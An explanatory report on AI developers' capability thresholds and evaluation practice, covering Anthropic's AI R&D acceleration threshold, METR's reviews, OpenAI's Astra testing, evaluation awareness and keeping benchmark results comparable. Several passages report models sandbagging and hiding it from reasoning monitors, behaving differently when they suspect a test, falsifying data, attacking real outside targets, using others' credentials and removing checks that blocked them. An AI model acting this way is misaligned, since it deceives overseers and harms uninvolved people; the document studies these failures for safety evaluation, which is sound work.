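Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI systems check them for threats, and systematic tests of how its models behave. Anthropic also writes in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses. These would serve as the missing trip levels.

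### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's November 2026 assessment is the most detailed outside evidence on this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. METR found that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR's conclusion that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

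The index figure doesn't establish that anyone has observed the doubling the policy describes, because it is slightly below 2 and its interval extends well to either side. The baseline may also be too low. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI, but METR compared the past year with a period that, as Infobae notes, may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's definition also refers to overall capabilities, while the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work.

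The evidence for the other conditions is stronger. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, so a share much lower than METR's tentative 80% could be enough. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

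The word "expect" is decisive. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's result is thus consistent with the definition and supports most of it, but only Anthropic's forecast meets the condition on pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from the report and the policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

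The other route to the threshold, full replacement of the research staff, is still some way off. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% by August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt with human oversight. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the remaining gap is mainly in judgement about which goals to pursue.

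It is harder to judge how far to trust the doubling. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, treating part of the rise as a one-off jump from the larger training run behind Anthropic's Mythos model. That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. Rodriguez adds that METR took the doubling more seriously because of the redacted evidence, and that the economist Karthik Tadepalli was convinced after a partial check with public data.

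The measured pace also depends on which models are counted. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 largely because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A pace rule that counted only released models would have given a lower reading at a later date.

An even closer case came in August, when Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that time. The measurement error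 is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

A trip level would have avoided that argument. The confidence interval for the 1.9 figure implies an s of roughly 0.23 doublings. Anthropic would have needed a trip level of about 1.5 to keep the chance of missing a true value of 2 at 5%, before any allowance for delay or growth. According to thezvi, the company had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. A rule with a margin would therefore have triggered around then, without waiting for a determination in November.

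The delay is especially long for a measure of pace, because a company needs several models to establish a trend and can test each one only after doing the research behind it. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. Allowing expectations to count is a sensible remedy, but outsiders can't check them, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

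Later in November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The threshold did not require this delay, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as a proactive step in an essay covered by Global News.

### Numbers or judgement

Experts agree that thresholds are useful but disagree on how to set them. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts for their views on 98 statements (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The participants generally wanted different thresholds for different decisions, such as whether to examine a model more closely, add safeguards, pause development or release the model. They also wanted thresholds that accounted for uncertainty and that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They didn't think that either companies or governments should set the thresholds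 alone.

The experts were divided on how to justify a particular threshold, how many tiers there should be and what part training compute should play. Most agreed that a company should disclose a breach, but they disagreed on what else it should do. The results are not a strong endorsement of thresholds, because the survey never asked directly whether they were a suitable tool and its wording may have implied that they were. Only 116 participants completed it.

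One objection to numerical levels is that the science is too immature. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that AI developers have neither the historical data nor a reliable way to predict new kinds of failure. It considers capability thresholds a workable compromise, since developers can measure a model's abilities more easily than the probability that it will cause a disaster. Anthropic goes further and declines to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, which can draw on the best evidence available at the time.

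A trip level based on a fixed test becomes useless once models saturate the test. The forum user wunan pointed to an Anthropic system card in which all of the company's tests of AI research skill were close to saturation. A precise number can also give false confidence, or encourage a company to train its models to stay just below it.

These are good reasons to distrust any single number, but judgement alone has done no better. In February 2026, Anthropic's risk report made a largely qualitative case about the dangers of automated research, supported by a survey of staff who used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the case in May and found that it didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size and with the detail and framing of its questions, and the argument overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI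 had automated all of it.

The people making such judgements usually work for the company that wants to continue, a conflict of interest that the surveyed experts recognised. A written number makes it easier to notice when they depart from the rule. METR could challenge "less than a factor of 2" because the claim rested on a figure of 1.97. If Anthropic had promised only to act on a "worrying" acceleration, METR would have had no figure to recalculate.

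Uncertainty about the right number is mostly a reason to leave a larger margin. If researchers disagree over whether the danger begins at a time horizon of 200 hours or 500, a company can set its limit at 200 and revise it when better evidence arrives. If nobody can defend even a rough range, any number would be arbitrary, and the company would do better to halt on a specific finding, such as a model breaking out of a secure test environment.

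A rule can also combine numbers and judgement, with a number triggering the halt automatically and a reasoned case for safety required to restart work. Staff could still call a halt on judgement alone if they saw a danger that no test covered, but they couldn't use their judgement to ignore the trip level. If a test became saturated, the rule could treat the trip level as crossed until the company had a harder test. Magic's promise to halt at 50% until it had adequate tests came close to this.

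## Testing each new model version

A trip level doesn't help if a company tests one model and then trains or runs a different one. This happens easily because a frontier model's weights change throughout training, and afterwards engineers keep giving it new tools, more computing time and better surrounding software. The company has to decide which of these changes require a new test and how soon to run it.

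### What counts as a new version

A model's capabilities can improve substantially without any change to its weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, calls such improvements "non-model gains". A developer can produce them by letting a model compute for longer on each task or by building tools and scaffolding around it. A user may also combine the model with something the developer never had, such as classified data on software flaws. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep by giving a language model a code browser, a debugger and other tools, and it became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models once researchers found a better way to use extra computing time. Tests of the models alone would have missed both results.

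On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. It did not launch a new model that day. An agent that works around the clock can attempt things that a chatbot with the same weights cannot. A change in the computing allowed per task should therefore count as a new version, as should a change in weights, tools or surrounding software.

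No company can spend weeks testing every software update. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a quicker first step, in which developers run part of a large benchmark and continue to the rest if the score comes close to an area of concern. This screen can miss a new kind of ability, though. The forum notes that a model with a new way of helping with laboratory work could need thorough testing even if its general scores are below those of the best models. A sensible rule would be to screen every change, and to run the full tests whenever a model gets a new type of tool or input, whatever its screening score.

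Even the full tests won't find everything a model could do with the best possible software. Goemans and colleagues call that upper limit "increasingly elusive" and suggest asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. For internal deployment, those resources are the AI company's own, so the test should allow at least as much computing power as staff can give the model in their work. Testing would get harder if models began to learn continuously while in use, because each copy could come to differ from the version that passed.

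### When to test

Benchmarks are not very informative during pretraining, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text at this stage. More can be measured during reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour during this training and uses the results in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run.

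The test before internal deployment is the last one before the model gets access to the company's own systems. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations at this point, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could use the model more widely as a coding agent. Anthropic's policy sets a looser deadline. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis. The model may have been in use for some time before the determination.

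Testing before release is usually the most thorough, since outside evaluators can take part. Testing has to continue after release because users keep finding better ways to run the model.

A company can schedule its tests by compute growth, by the calendar or by events such as a new version. Anthropic's October 2024 policy combined compute and time. It required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. At the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's hypothetical example, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If compute instead grew 9-fold every six months, the fourfold rise would take less than four months and trigger the test earlier. The time limit also covers gains that the compute figure leaves out.

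If tests are scheduled only by the calendar, models improve more between tests as progress speeds up. With tests every six months, a model's time horizon would grow about 1.8-fold between tests at the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, and about 3.2-fold at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

Event-based tests adapt to the pace of development, but someone has to decide what counts as an event. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed before, but it doesn't publish a risk report with each new model. The policy gives no number for "significantly", so the company judges the size of the change before outsiders have seen the evidence.

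A test result can go out of date within two months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on a test of debugging real research experiments, and OpenAI concluded that the model was still below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached that threshold in November. A company that tested only every six months would still have been relying on the September result. The safest schedule is to test at whichever of the three triggers comes first.

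### Elicitation and false passes

Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do. If testers put too little effort into it, a model capable of scoring above the trip level may score below it, and work will continue.

Refusals are a common cause of such false passes. OpenAI has a private test of 60 questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%, which OpenAI treats as a cautious upper bound. For some other biology tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model that it hasn't trained to refuse.

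A test can also end too early. When OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, it took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so they would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) limits each task in one set of hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that without the limit, models would succeed too often for the institute to calculate a reliable time horizon. The limit helps in plotting a trend, but a company deciding whether to halt development needs to know what the model can do without it.

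The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects an ability. In the same round of testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a single attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time, while ten attempts would miss it only about 3% of the time. If one successful attack could do serious damage, the rule should count any success as crossing the threshold rather than average the attempts.

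Contamination, where a model has seen test material in training, inflates its score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models attack known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI believes the model may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

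None of these precautions deals with a model that deliberately underperforms. To see whether it would notice, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When the instructions also told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly every case for Sol but fewer than 11% for Astra. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether they would underperform on their own. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did. A hidden drop of 16 percentage points could easily move a model's score from above a trip level to below it.

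### The Astra finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Staff had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

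"Cannot rule out" is a much stricter standard than "has shown". Under that standard, OpenAI acted on preliminary results 27 days before it released Astra and stated that the model did meet the threshold. A company that waited for proof would have spent those weeks developing the model under the old controls. But OpenAI already had internal work to pause, so Astra had been in use under weaker controls before anyone established how capable it was.

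The evidence OpenAI published in September relied heavily on experts, partly because the benchmarks had become too easy. The company had retired the tests it used for the High level. In the trials closest to the wording of the Critical threshold, the experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, let it run up to 64 subagents, and offered no ideas of their own. Astra's first browser attack worked only on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, but after 12 more hours Astra had adapted it to the official release. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

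The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes success against a browser and an operating system. Whether that meets the threshold is a matter of judgement. OpenAI was right to err on the side of caution when deciding on safeguards.

### What the outside testers could conclude

Five outside organisations tested Astra before its release, and the system card summarises their results. Gray Swan measured how often instructions hidden in untrusted content could make the model take harmful actions, and estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table covers the other four, whose results are more relevant to a halt. Irregular is a security company, SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for deception in AI models.

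| Tester and subject | What the tester found | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: hacking | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 | Whether Astra can break fully hardened targets: Irregular saw no successful attack on one |
| SecureBio: biology | Record scores on two virology tests, but a lower score than GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test | Whether Astra's best answer on one task would work in practice |
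| UK AISI: behaviour | In simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly | How far Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated affected its actions |
| UK AISI: ease of monitoring | Without writing out its reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 31 minutes on mathematics problems, against 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether Astra would evade monitors in practice |
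| Apollo Research: deception | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task; GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 | Whether the model is aligned |

Irregular's results support a large gain in hacking ability but not, on their own, the Critical finding. OpenAI could still be right, because its experts chose different targets and gave Astra a great deal of computing power. But if the rule had required an outside tester to demonstrate the capability, Astra would probably have stayed below the threshold based on Irregular's work.

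Apollo had three days to test Astra. It measured a very low rate of falsification, but Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. Rodriguez writes that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. This is a fair summary of Apollo's position, but Irregular and SecureBio were measuring capability and had clear results, and OpenAI also relied on its own tests and safeguards.

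A rule that requires outside testing has to account for testers who can't get access to the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a September letter in which UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The article also mentions reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If an outside test is missing or inconclusive, the rule should treat the model as not yet having passed it. Otherwise a company could satisfy the rule by giving testers too little time.

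### Evaluation awareness

The doubts about Apollo's results apply to nearly every test of behaviour. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may have considered this without being sure of it or behaving differently because of it. But when suspicion is this common, testers have almost no trials without it to use for comparison.

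How often a model suspects it is being tested depends partly on how realistic the test is. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue them with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these trials, far below the rates in Apollo's scenarios but above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness. OpenAI notes that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial.

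These rates mostly measure what a model writes down. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separately examined whether models tend to distinguish a test from real use and whether they are able to. Separating the two matters because a model may be able to tell the difference without mentioning it.

Anthropic also had an investigator with tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal activity review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of them, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse. This gap is serious because a reader who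 knows only the 43% figure can't tell which way to correct the other results.

OpenAI found one case in which models behaved worse when they seemed to suspect a test. In a November study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although they were far more likely to mention being evaluated there.

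Results depended heavily on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and in 23% where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the ranking was still useful. But the match between test and real cases was only approximate, and six models is a small sample.

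### What a pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that a badly behaved model would have failed it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would misbehave seriously in real use. If 95% of well-behaved models pass the test and only 10% of badly behaved ones do, a pass lowers that chance to under 3%. If badly behaved models usually recognise the test and 90% of them pass, a pass lowers it only to 19%. Failing this weaker test would still raise the chance from 20% to 33%.

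A failed test should trigger the circuit breaker's halt even if the model may have misbehaved only because it believed that nothing was real. An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 is a strong argument against discounting such failures. During a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A pass should need support from other evidence.

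Monitoring real work is one source of evidence about a new version. The tasks are the ones that matter, and the model is less likely to treat them as a test. But monitors miss things, rare failures may take months to appear, and monitoring can't start until the model is in use. Replaying real tasks avoids some of these problems. In OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is better evidence of improvement than a pass on a fixed test, though it can't account for cases in which a model treated the task as a test without mentioning it.

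OpenAI also gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. It reports that these audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. These searches can find failures that nobody thought to write a test for. If a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so the record should include how much computing power the auditors used.

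Nearly all of these methods depend to some extent on a model's written reasoning, which UK AISI finds is becoming less reliable as models solve harder problems without it. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to look for awareness that doesn't appear in the text. A company can already do some of this itself, as Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 show, but outside testers can't if they have only three days and can see only the model's reasoning.

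## Keeping results comparable from one model version to the next

A circuit breaker compares each new result with a trip level that the company set earlier, often with a different test and an older model in mind. The comparison can fail even if the company carried out every test competently. Suppose one model has a time horizon of 10 hours and its successor, tested three months later, has a horizon of 20. The successor may be twice as capable. But the company may also have replaced some of the tasks, or the successor may have recognised the test and acted differently. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, as time horizon does, the reported change is a product:

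reported change = change in the model × change in the test × change in behaviour under test

A result can change from one model version to the next because the model changed, the test changed, or the model behaved differently under test. The rule is meant to track only the first. Changes in the test include new tasks, a new tokenizer, a corrected scoring program or more elicitation effort, such as a larger computing budget. Behaviour under test can change because of evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. Changes in the test and in behaviour under test are both measurement drift. Drift can raise or lower a result, so a company that looks only at the total change may mistake drift for progress or miss progress that drift has hidden.

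### Anchor models

An anchor model is an older model that a company keeps and retests whenever the test changes. Its weights stay the same, so any change in its result must come from the test or from chance.

In an illustrative case, the older model scores 10 hours on the old task set and 8 hours on the new one. The ratio is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, so the new set gives results 20% lower for the same ability. A trip level of 24 hours on the old set is therefore equivalent to 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 hours on the new one. The successor scored 20 hours on the new set, so it has crossed the trip level and work must stop. If the company had left the level at 24 hours, the successor would have passed because its score would have been four hours below the limit.

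The same correction changes the estimated pace of progress. On the new set alone, the result rose from 8 hours to 20, a factor of 2.5, while the uncorrected results show only a doubling, from 10 hours to 20. A company that missed this would also set its margin too narrow, because the margin depends on how fast models improve.

The conversion assumes that one ratio holds across the whole range of results. That is reasonable if the company corrected a scoring error that affected all tasks alike, but not if the change affected some task lengths more than others. If the company removed short tasks that were easy to cheat on and kept the long ones, horizons of a few minutes would fall while horizons of many hours hardly changed. A ratio taken from a weak anchor model would then be badly wrong near the trip level. The best anchors are the models with results closest to that level, and a company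 needs several of them to check whether the ratio is steady.

Published results sometimes include an anchor by accident, in the form of a model scored on both versions of a test. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* lists scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.0 on version 2.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.6 on version 2.1, a gap of 7.4 points. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 on version 2.0 and 78.2 on version 2.1. If the newer version lowers every model's score by about 4.5 points, the gap between the two Claude models shrinks to about 3. This estimate is rough, because the software around the models also differed between some of the tests.

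Anchors don't detect contamination. Contamination raises the new model's score but not the anchor's, so the gain looks like a change in the model. To detect it, a company needs fresh or private tasks. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had trained the model on the public test questions from ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test, as well as the public training questions. It also replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from a semi-private set it had not trained on.

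### How METR rescored older models

METR (2026) carried out the best-documented exercise of this kind. In January 2026, it enlarged its set of time-horizon tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect framework. METR then retested 14 of the 33 models it had already estimated. Seven of the pairs of old and new estimates appear below, each with its ratio and the trip level it would give if the old level were 24 hours.

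| Anchor model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Ratio | Converted trip level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 15.6 hours |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 | 10.2 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 | 25.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 | 28.2 hours |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 | 30.9 hours |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 | 37.2 hours |
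| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 | 26.6 hours |

No single ratio fits these models. The measured horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell, while those of the five newer models rose. A company that used only GPT-4 would have lowered its trip level sharply, even though the newer models are better anchors and their ratios would raise it. The geometric mean of the five newer ratios is about 1.23, which gives a trip level of 29.5 hours. But these five models had horizons of one to five hours, and the table doesn't show that their ratios would hold at 24 hours. A cautious company would use the lowest of the five ratios and set the level at 25.7 hours until it had a stronger anchor.

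METR also separated the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models it compared had almost the same horizons in both systems. METR concluded that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the changes, and that most came from the new tasks and from chance. Chance can distort a comparison that relies on a single anchor. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 when only the software changed, although its average score was not significantly different.

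The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR thought this was probably because the added tasks differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the series was measuring a slightly different quantity. It considered the new set better overall and accepted the change. Some readers paid more attention to the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, said the most relevant news for people following AI was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster".

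Whatever the reason for the faster trend, the circuit breaker's trip level needs to be recalculated. In the earlier example of a 330-hour limit and quarterly tests, the shorter doubling time would lower the trip level from about 119 hours to 106, even though no model had changed.

METR couldn't retest every older model. Some were no longer available to the public, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It tested two others on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them, but only in the old software. An AI company owns its old models, so it can retest them as long as it keeps the weights and a working copy of the software that runs them.

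### Converting log-perplexity

Log-perplexity needs a different conversion because a language model can't simply switch to another tokenizer. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts a text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

The remedy is to divide the loss by the amount of text rather than the number of tokens. Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one. The conversion is

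bits per byte = loss ÷ ln 2 ÷ bytes per token

where dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, turns natural logarithms into bits. A loss of 0.80 with tokens that average 4.0 bytes comes to 0.80 ÷ 0.693 ÷ 4.0, or about 0.289 bits per byte. A loss of 0.88 with tokens of 4.4 bytes gives the same figure, so the two models predict the text equally well.

Suppose a company sets its trip level at a loss of 0.80 and then adopts the tokenizer with longer tokens. It has to move the level to 0.88. Lower loss means a more capable model, so a new model with a loss of 0.85 (0.279 bits per byte) has already crossed the adjusted level. Anyone who still compared its loss with 0.80 would wrongly think the model had not yet reached the trip level.

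This conversion is exact for a given text if the company counts the bytes per token on that text, but it doesn't help if the text changes. The lowest achievable error may differ between two collections of code, so a model's errors on them need not differ by a fixed ratio or a fixed amount, and the company would again need several anchors. OpenAI avoids this problem for now by testing every model on the same snapshot of its code. But using code makes it hard to extend the series to older models. OpenAI notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't be judged fairly on how well they predict code, given what they trained on, and that general text would be better for comparing them with later models.

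OpenAI's published series may also span a tokenizer change. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures aren't corrected for the switch from cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to GPT-4o's o200k. According to t3n's *Merkwürdige GPT-4o-Antworten*, the newer tokenizer has more than 200,000 tokens and mainly improved support for languages other than English, so its effect on code could be small. But if the tokens in OpenAI's code became 5% longer, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91.

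An uncorrected tokenizer switch would understate progress. Part of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could then be an artefact, and pretraining would have improved more in those years than the series shows. The steep fall in 2026 would be unaffected if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout. Publishing bits per byte, or the bytes per token for each model, would show whether the switch distorted the series. thezvi adds that OpenAI admits its held-out data is limited in size, which is a reason to be careful with small differences between neighbouring models.

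### Linking many benchmarks

AI tests become useless so quickly that a company may go through several in a few years. An old anchor model may score zero on the newest test, while a new model scores close to 100% on the oldest. No single model can then link the oldest test to the newest, but a chain of intermediate models can.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, built such a chain from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They gave each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty and a slope for how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores no better than guessing, one far above it scores near 100%, and the scores in between follow an S-curve. A simple version of the curve, for a test on which guessing earns nothing, is

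score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

In a simple example, an old test has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a new, harder test have a slope of 1. Model A scores 88% on the old test, which corresponds to a capability of 2. It scores 27% on the new test. On the curve, that score corresponds to a capability one unit below the test's difficulty, so the new test has a difficulty of 3. Model B, which never took the old test, scores 73% on the new one. That puts its capability one unit above the new test's difficulty, at 4, so it would have scored about 98% on the old test. Model A took both tests, so it is the anchor that puts them on the same scale. In practice, a statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which requires many overlapping results.

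This method does not assume one fixed ratio, because each benchmark has its own slope. It also takes little extra work, since it uses existing results. Epoch AI continues to update the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

The simulated doubling happened at a single clear moment, and real changes may be more gradual. On one actual benchmark, Epoch AI found that about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived gave it little statistical power to detect a change. The index also reduces ability to one number and has the same faults as its benchmarks. If developers train their models to do well on popular tests, the index rises too. Because the program estimates everything jointly, new results can shift the scores of old models, so a trip level on this scale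 has to specify the version of the index.

Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch's public index, and the two are easy to confuse. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised the name of its internal index to distinguish it from Epoch's. The amount of data behind each figure also varies. R&D World reports a value of 155.5 for Opus 4.8, between 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.8 value from a small subset of the data.

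How a company models the trend can matter as much as the scores. Anthropic had described its recent progress as a one-time jump. As thezvi recounts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company found in November that a lasting change of slope fitted the data better. It estimated progress at 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of its 100 refits came out at 2 or more. METR's estimate from the same index was almost identical but had a much wider interval, so comparing only the central figures would hide how differently the analysts judged the uncertainty.

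### Behaviour under test and the Claude sandbox series

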